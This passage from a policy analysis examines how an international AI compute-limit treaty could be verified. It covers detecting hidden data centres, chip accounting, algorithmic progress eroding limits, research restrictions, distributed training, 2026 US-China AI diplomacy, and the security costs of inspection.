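| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What searchers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nobody's permission |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works in part | Fails | Access to airspace |
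| Electricity records | Works | Works in part | Works in part | Fails | Help from utilities |
| Documents, informants and other human sources | Works | Works | Works in part | Works in part | Varies |

Satellites can't identify smaller data centres because their cooling doesn't look unusual. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents normally uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

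Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners have such loads too. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW. Intelligence agencies could examine the larger sites one by one, but examining all the smaller ones would be very hard.

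The 10 MW figure for satellites comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier for detecting data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection begins to fail.

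Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their size limit depends on this one open study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but searchers who tried harder might find smaller sites.

A data centre's visibility to satellites also depends on its power use and heat, not its computing speed. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Ten megawatts would therefore support almost 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's hardware, but fewer than 5,000 with Horinger's. An undeclared Chinese site would be easier to find than an American one of the same computing capacity, as long as it used Chinese chips and these remained less efficient.

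Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding deliberately concealed sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at finding those of 10,000. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but say that researchers have studied concealment too little to be confident about its limits. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty and found them easiest to detect during construction and maintenance.

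### How many chips are unaccounted for

If inspectors knew how many chips were missing, they would know how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten try to estimate this from Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, who are grouped together in the data, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They also report that the catalogue of data centres gave a location for 15% of the chips.

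These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which would then be about 20 million. The 15% figure is based instead on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same sites would make up about 12% of 20.2 million.

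The catalogue has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage roughly tripled in about a year, so many sites were missing in 2025 simply because nobody had catalogued them yet. More than half of global AI compute may still be missing. Researchers have concentrated on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and they say that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Clymer's classifier still worked at 10 MW, so a more thorough search should find many more sites.

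The ownership figures still end with 2025, and the bound of a million is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides total sales among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, rather than tracking individual chips. Its range for the chips that Google designs for itself is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one company's chips is larger than the million supposedly unaccounted for. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, so if the data count them at all, they must be included in other owners' totals. A known owner can also have an undeclared site, because the data show who bought the chips, not where they are.

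Even if a million were the right number, the bound would be very loose. A million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^27, the highest ban threshold in any of the proposals, in 29 days. The bound could become useful only if owners had to account for each chip at a declared address, as they would under a registry.

Public data would also help China find American data centres more than it would help the United States find Chinese ones. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. They publish accounts, and many of the permits for their sites are online. Chinese buyers appear in the ownership data only as a single group, and outsiders can't count on finding permits for sites in China. The United States would have to rely more on secret intelligence, or on records China had to share under a treaty.

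### Putting the clues together

No single clue is enough, because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber hidden data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that one hidden site stands among 10,000 buildings of a plausible size. If satellite analysis flags 90% of hidden sites and 1% of ordinary buildings, searchers get about 100 false leads. Suppose electricity records flag 80% of hidden sites and 5% of ordinary buildings. If the errors are unrelated, only about five false leads pass both tests. The hidden site passes both with probability

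0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Requiring both clues makes the list short enough to investigate, but it loses more than a quarter of the hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, which seems too optimistic because electricity and heat are two measures of the same energy. A cold-storage warehouse may have both an unusually steady electrical load and an unusual amount of cooling equipment, so both methods could wrongly flag it. Human sources would add more, because a builder or an engineer may know what the building is for.

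A search would probably proceed in stages. Analysts would first compare chip sales records with the declared sites to see whether any chips are missing and who last had them. They would then look for candidate buildings in satellite images and, if the treaty gave them access, in utility records. Intelligence agencies could then focus on the remaining candidates. Intercepted network traffic would help little, because chips that train a model together exchange most of their data inside the site. Sensors near a building could pick up vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions, which would help to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Finally, inspectors could request a challenge inspection, which should settle the matter unless the host blocks it, as the United States or China could under MIRI's agreement.

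*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, and notes that both have strong precedents. Besides protecting informants, a treaty could reward them, as the US Senate's bill on chip smuggling would. Several proposals would also track where AI researchers work, since a secret project needs people with rare skills.

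These measures would work best against a company that was hiding a site from its own government. A government that ran the site itself could choose staff it trusted and prosecute anyone who talked. An engineer there would be unlikely to call a hotline run by the same government, so the treaty would need to let staff report directly to the international agency or another member state. Even then, the government might be able to punish the informant's family.

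### What a hidden site could do

The danger from an undiscovered site depends on its size and how long it runs. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each proposed training limit, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in some existing laws, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
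| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

With MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, every time would be about 2.5 times shorter.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest hidden cluster that could break a limit of L FLOP within a year:

N = L / (0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7)

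Dividing the limit by the number of operations that one H100-equivalent performs in a year gives about 80 H100-equivalents for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 800 for 10^25, 8,000 for 10^26 and 80,000 for 10^27.

A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. If nobody hides anything and satellites can detect sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, searchers should find any site that could break a 10^27 limit within a year, and most of those that could break a 10^26 limit. They would have little chance of finding a cluster of 80 H100-equivalents, and MIRI's plan allows two years to search for clusters that small.

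Hidden data centres could also break the loose limits. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, would reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten months. It could match the largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in under five months. A site with 10,000 would need four years to match that run.

Safety, though, depends on how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, which nobody knows. If it took 10^26 FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need ten months to train one, whatever limit the treaty set. The same site would break MIRI's limit after three days, but the resulting model would be no larger than many that already exist. A search might therefore find the site too late to prevent a violation but early enough to prevent a catastrophe. This margin would shrink if developers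 learned to build dangerous models with less compute or to spread training over many small sites.

### What states could find, and how long a secret would last

Published research probably understates what governments could detect. Clymer worked alone, and Epoch AI's researchers rely mainly on public documents and images anyone can buy. A major power has its own reconnaissance satellites, informants and intercepted messages, and can question chip sellers and banks. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect, and say it is hard to estimate from public information how small a site these agencies could find.

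This is a reasonable reply to their conclusion, but outsiders can't check it. The government that hides a site also has skilled intelligence services and knows roughly what its rival can see. An agency that finds a site may be unwilling to reveal how it did so, which makes it harder to convince other treaty members. Commercial satellite images are less detailed, but anyone can examine them.

The other reply is that secrets get harder to keep as more people know them and more time passes. Let n be the number of people who know about a site, q the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, and t the time in years. If they act independently, the chance of exposure is

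P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

If each of 100 people has a 1% chance per year of exposing the site, the probability of exposure is under 1% after three days, about 55% after ten months, and over 99.9% after eight years. On these assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would almost certainly reach 10^24 FLOP before being exposed, but would almost certainly be exposed before reaching 10^27.

Construction adds to the risk of exposure. If the same 100 people had spent 20 months building the site, as long as Huawei took to open its first building at Horinger, there would be an 81% chance that one of them had exposed it before the first training run. This result depends heavily on each person's 1% yearly chance of exposing the site, which is only an illustration. If that chance were 0.1%, because the government had chosen loyal staff or frightened them, the 81% would fall to 15%.

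A strict treaty would therefore require searchers to find most sites before the sites start computing, and watching for construction gives them the most time. They can also look for construction that predates the treaty. Researchers used archived satellite images to date the first land clearing at Horinger to October 2023, two years before Epoch AI launched its catalogue. Governments could start searching such archives systematically now, without a treaty or each other's permission.

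## Does a compute limit keep working as AI needs less compute?

A fixed limit weakens every year, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. The hidden sites that inspectors have to find also get smaller. Performing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 H100-equivalents. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, then after five years 33 could train an equally capable model in the same time, too few to find by satellite.

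The parties could keep lowering the limit, as Miotti expected in his 2023 draft. But at that rate, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years, and its threshold for unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to a fifteenth of one H100. Lowering the limit therefore works only for a while, and how long depends on how fast methods improve.

### How fast methods improve

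Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a run of C FLOP carried out t years from now will match a run with today's methods of

C × g^t

The standard historical figure for g is about 3. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly models came to need less compute to predict text equally well. They estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If it fell threefold each year, then after five years 10^24 FLOP would be enough to do what previously took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in California's SB 53.

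A treaty might slow the fall in how much compute AI needs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.5 a year under MIRI's agreement, a figure based on correspondence with its drafters. After five years, 10^24 FLOP would then achieve only what about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP could at the start, or roughly twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

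The historical figure covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute:

yearly gain in efficiency = e^(b/k)

Here b is how much capability rises in a year at constant compute, and k is how much it rises when compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. With b at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the yearly gain is a factor of about 6. But the estimate of k uses only twelve models, from three generations of Meta's Llama, and the results for the separate generations range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

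In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI instead measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a dozen levels, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median 16-fold reduction per year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

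One critic replied that the method couldn't be reliable because its results ranged from almost no progress to gains of many thousandfold, depending on the level and dataset. Newer models may also score better because developers trained them for the tests, or because they spend more compute on each answer. Yet the same critic forecast that the compute needed for one level of capability would fall about 13-fold in a year, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely result. A single comparison also supports fast catch-up. With about a tenth of the training compute, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed one released seven and a half months earlier.

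Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can use distillation to copy a stronger model. Under a treaty, the strongest existing models would still be available for this, and anyone could use those with published weights. But once the small models had caught up, there would be no stronger new model to learn from. Extending Scher's figures over many years would therefore be a mistake. If the compute needed fell 16-fold every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would after five years match one of 10^30 FLOP, which is about 2,000 times the largest run known to Epoch AI.

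Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. This covers all training, including post-training. The article also describes a critique of the 2024 estimate, which its author helped to produce. According to the critique, that estimate wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Treaty negotiators can reasonably plan for compute needs to fall several-fold each year, but they can't rule out a much slower or faster decline.

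### Would a limit slow progress by itself?

These estimates come from years when developers were also using more and more compute. If some methods help only in large training runs, a limit would reduce the benefit of those methods as well as the size of the runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for this by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, whereas the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference seemed to come from two changes that matter more at larger scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. By their reconstruction,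 these two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The experiments were tiny, however. The largest used about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities have improved recently without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than larger scale does.

A limit could also slow the search for new methods, because researchers need compute for experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which research progress depends on experimental compute. They looked at the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which had doubled every seven months. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of these tasks also grows half as fast. The result assumes that AI systems don't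 start accelerating research on their own. It gives some reason to expect slower progress under a treaty, but a limit on single training runs would slow it less than the model implies if companies could still run many small experiments.

### What a pre-training limit doesn't count

Developers can add a lot of capability after pre-training. In the studies collected in Epoch AI's article, a single post-training technique often improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gained about tenfold on science and mathematics tests.

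A treaty can also count post-training, and MIRI's agreement has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% of the pre-training compute for the great majority of the models he studied. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 10% is 10^23, so MIRI's limit would leave room for an ordinary amount of post-training but prevent the much heavier post-training that some recent models, such as Grok 4, have had.

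Inference compute is harder to include in a limit, because the extra reasoning that improves a model's answers doesn't add to its training total. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it through extra inference. The main obstacle to this is that many current techniques plateau. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, but researchers keep working to raise these plateaus.

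*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-threshold rules and finds that none places any duty on inference. Adding inference to the FLOP total would work badly. When a regulator approves a training run, nobody knows how much people will use the finished model, and a popular menu-translation service might perform more operations than a dangerous project. A limit on how fast one model may run, like Aguirre's, avoids that problem, but it also weakens over time as running a model of given ability takes less compute. After adjusting for better hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that this requirement falls each year at close to the same rate as the compute needed for pre-training.

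*Beyond Training* recommends keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding separate rules for models in use. That is sensible for domestic law, but under a treaty, inspectors would also have to check what the chips do after training ends.

### Restricting the research

If better methods undermine the limit, a treaty could try to stop people from developing them, as MIRI's agreement would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance. It leaves open exactly what to forbid, but the main candidates are those in MIRI's agreement: research on general-purpose capabilities, on AI chips, and on training methods that could escape inspection.

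Research on new methods is hard to detect because it can require little equipment. An analysis of the new methods in two strong models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that about half could be developed with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips. There are also few relevant experts, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide.

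Scher lists 28 measures, not all of which are ready or necessarily desirable. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most against secret projects. Intelligence agencies could watch for suspicious hiring and chip rentals, and governments could pay informants and offer them and their families asylum. An international judge could also approve searches, which could find evidence because researchers usually keep records of their experiments.

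Known AI companies would have to accept much closer supervision. Inspectors could work at the companies full-time, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publishing them. Scher prefers automated checks, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports only signs of forbidden research. Inspectors would still need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

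Scher's most useful proposal may be to review the methods used in training runs at declared sites. Anyone who secretly discovered a better method would then struggle to use it on the largest clusters, because reviewers would see that it was new. Secret discoveries would still be useful in a secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

Scher thinks whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be easy to start, but he is unsure overall how easily countries could verify the restrictions. He guesses, speculatively by his own account, that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut work on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, efficiency would improve by at most about 12% a year. Rahman assumes it would improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, which could hold even if the ban worked much less well than Scher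 guesses.

### The cost to free inquiry

Such a ban would seriously restrict science. Computer scientists often share code and results openly, but some would need permission to publish or even to begin a project. Under the stricter measures, they might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that inspectors monitor. Scher acknowledges that officials could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

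Officials would also struggle to decide which research to restrict, because nobody can reliably predict what it will lead to. A method that reduces the compute needed for training helps a hospital as well as a secret laboratory. Researchers who study how to control AI also need to experiment with training methods, and officials afraid of making a mistake might refuse to let them.

Governments already restrict some knowledge. The US government, for example, can keep a patent application secret for security reasons. But nuclear weapons research never had as many peaceful uses as AI research, and a nuclear physicist with a new idea still needed rare material to test it. A ban on AI research would have to rely more on watching people than nuclear controls did.

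A narrower rule would restrict large experiments but allow theory and small experiments. It would intrude much less, and inspectors could enforce it largely through the compute limit. But it would miss many of the ideas that developers first test on a few chips. I think a treaty should start with the narrower rule, because nobody has shown how much extra delay a general ban would produce, while the harm to research would be immediate. Someone who expected any further progress to be catastrophic would have reason to accept the general ban.

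### When AI systems do the research

Both versions of the rule become harder to enforce if AI systems can do the research. Today a secret project needs skilled people, who might reveal it. Once AI systems can replace them, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Copies are easy to make, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than closely monitoring a person. Declared data centres could use software to detect requests for forbidden research, or run only approved models. But the software would have to examine what people ask their AI systems, which raises the same privacy problem as Plan A's taps, and it wouldn't cover undeclared sites. Governments could instead try to prevent models from becoming good at AI research, for instance by limiting how much code is in their training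 data. But evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so they could miss a dangerous model.

Automating AI research might also make efficiency improve much faster. Economists say the returns to research are above 1 if doubling all the research effort so far would more than double efficiency. In that case, AI systems that improve AI research could set off an accelerating cycle. Estimates of the returns range from below 1 to above it. According to the Epoch AI article, a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme outcome, since some methods have to be tested in large training runs. The article still gives roughly a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year if AI research were automated. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would then allow what takes 10^29 FLOP today.

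A compute limit would make such an acceleration less likely if it also restricted the chips available for research. Capping only the size of single training runs would do little, because thousands of AI systems could still work on better methods in declared data centres.

### Training across many sites

Better methods also let developers split a training run across separate sites. In Rahman's model, developers can use unregistered hardware for runs above the proposed limits, at extra cost, but he extrapolates well beyond published experiments.

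*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation controls all the sites, as leading companies already do when they combine several data centres. In decentralised training, many volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Decentralised training is harder to govern because there may be no operator for a regulator to order to stop. It could also spread control of AI more widely and let people contribute private data without handing it over. Neither method reduces the compute that training needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect limits on the supply of chips to remain useful.

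Rahman rates six countermeasures. The ratings are his judgments about how well each would work if governments adopted it.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
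| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry works well against scattered training, which is less efficient and therefore needs more chips. If many registered chips stopped reporting their location at once, inspectors would have a warning. The registry's weakness is that many older chips already in use can't report their location, and an evader could combine them with newer ones.

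The memory threshold would close a gap in rules that count only speed. A chip's memory determines how large a model it can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would require any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s to be registered, even if its chips were slow. He estimates this would raise the cost of a large forbidden training run by about half and make the evader operate around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

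More sites also mean more people who might report the violation. An evader needs staff to buy, install and repair the equipment, and each of them could claim a whistleblower's reward. Large purchases also leave financial records, at least in market economies.

Inspecting one site could expose the others. Short-notice visits between rivals have a precedent, since the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 nuclear inspections a year under their last arms treaty. Rahman advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time, because some networks can keep running after losing a site.

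He advises against the two measures aimed at the internet. A bandwidth cap strict enough to work would slow ordinary home connections, and a determined state could avoid it anyway. Traffic monitoring is a worse option because most traffic is encrypted and its volume alone reveals too little.

### How much time a limit could buy

Suppose that a dangerous model would take D FLOP to train with today's methods. If a treaty limits training to L FLOP and methods become g times as efficient each year, developers can build the model legally after

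t = ln(D/L) / ln(g)

years. Without a treaty, they would get there sooner because they would also use more compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, which gives about 11. A training limit stops the first two and leaves the third.

Nobody knows D, so the table uses 10^29 FLOP as an illustration. It starts from the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and shows the number of years until developers could train the dangerous model without breaking the limit.

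| Yearly gain from better methods | No treaty | Limit of 10^27 FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 times | 2.2 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 3 times, slowed to 1.5 by the treaty | 2.2 | 11.4 | 28.4 |

At the historical rate, the limit in *A Narrow Path* would delay the model by about two years and MIRI's by about eight. If the treaty slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit in *A Narrow Path* would delay it slightly longer than MIRI's would without the slowdown. Slowing research could therefore add as much delay as making the limit a thousand times stricter, but it would be much harder to verify.

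These figures assume that everyone complies, that AI systems don't greatly accelerate research, and that a dangerous model has to be trained from scratch. The last assumption makes the treaty look more effective. Models trained before it took effect would remain available, and a developer could improve one with new post-training methods and more inference. If one of those models were already close to dangerous, even the strictest limit on new training might delay a dangerous model only briefly.

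## Would the United States and China accept inspection and keep the agreement?

A compute limit delays dangerous AI only if the main powers comply with it, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to any limit yet. By early December 2026 they had set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also described an unwritten understanding about military AI, but none of these arrangements would give inspectors access to data centres.

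### What the two governments have agreed

In late September 2026, President Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In China's account, Xi told Trump that they could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

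The American and Chinese accounts differed even on terminology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the Americans had adopted, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

As the summit ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress and estimated the American lead at a year or more. His remark that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, comes close to rejecting inspection in principle.

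Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, this time to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

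Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the regional summit there, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements from the meeting, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

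| Subject | What the governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits | Any limit on AI |
| Incident channel | Direct contact about serious incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Testing | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Whether either side will see the other's results |
| Military AI | Human involvement in decisions, by Bessent's account | A written text, and any way to check |

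Trump has not ruled out all regulation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Beijing sounds more favourable to regulation, but agreeing to keep AI under human control doesn't commit China to smaller training runs. Chinese state media also attacked Amodei's call to slow down.

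Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, doubts that summits will change the American decision to compete with China. The incident channel could still help a later treaty, because officials who have to report accidents to each other will need shared definitions and contacts on the other side.

### Why inspection can make a country less safe

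An inspector who learns enough to reassure a rival may also learn how to harm the host country. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. In August 2026, Mark Daley applied their argument to AI in War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication.

Let A be the least access that would convince the rival, and B the most access the host can grant without revealing weaknesses the rival could exploit in a crisis or war. Inspection is acceptable only if

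A ≤ B

for both countries. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. As Daley points out, no technical expert had worked out either number. Each expressed how much doubt or exposure a government was willing to accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so a compromise on five might not have been enough. They left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year.

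The United States and the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspection in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The Americans chose a plant at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked much like part of the SS-20, so the inspectors checked vehicles leaving the plant and could X-ray missile canisters, but they had no right to enter the production buildings. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

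Gate inspections worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory by road or rail. Inspectors at a chip-packaging plant could work in much the same way, so counting chips resembles the problem that negotiators solved in 1987. But a trained model is a file that can leave a data centre over a cable, so inspectors would have to learn what happened inside to know whether anyone had trained it. That makes checking computations closer to the problem that negotiators failed to solve in 1963.

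China has received hundreds of international inspections since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. However, it has refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons while its own arsenal is much smaller than theirs. This history suggests that China might object less to inspectors than to a limit that kept it behind.

Data centres are harder to open to inspectors than chemical plants in one respect, because the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. According to Daley, inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. He cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare a missile silo, which is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological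 weapons in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but it has many possible uses, like a fermenter.

MIRI's agreement makes this worse and doesn't seem to resolve the problem. It would give each power a register of the other's clusters and their locations while also permitting attacks on a violator's AI facilities, so a general could treat the register as a target list.

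### How solving one problem can worsen another

Better technology doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. Satellites and sensors let states check more while entering fewer buildings, but Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another.

Suppose a data centre regularly confirms that its chips stayed within the rules. Each confirmation reveals little, but a rival with good analytical software could combine a year of them with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers. It might infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from the timing of the confirmations, and how reliable the country's chips are from the outages. It could also keep the data and analyse them again in five years with better AI. The host will expect this and want to reveal less. That leaves the rival less sure that the host is complying, and opponents of the treaty in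 the rival's country can use this doubt to demand closer inspection.

Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability, which means that the proof of compliance should be separable from everything else and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Privacy-preserving checks are meant to meet part of this requirement, but Daley says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a nation state.

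His argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on what a treaty allows. If a site's racks are sealed and its power is off, repeated checks reveal almost nothing new. Inspections reveal the most under a permissive agreement, where chips keep running and inspectors have to ask detailed questions about them, so governments that want to keep more of the benefits of AI will have to expose more of their secrets.

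### When does cheating pay?

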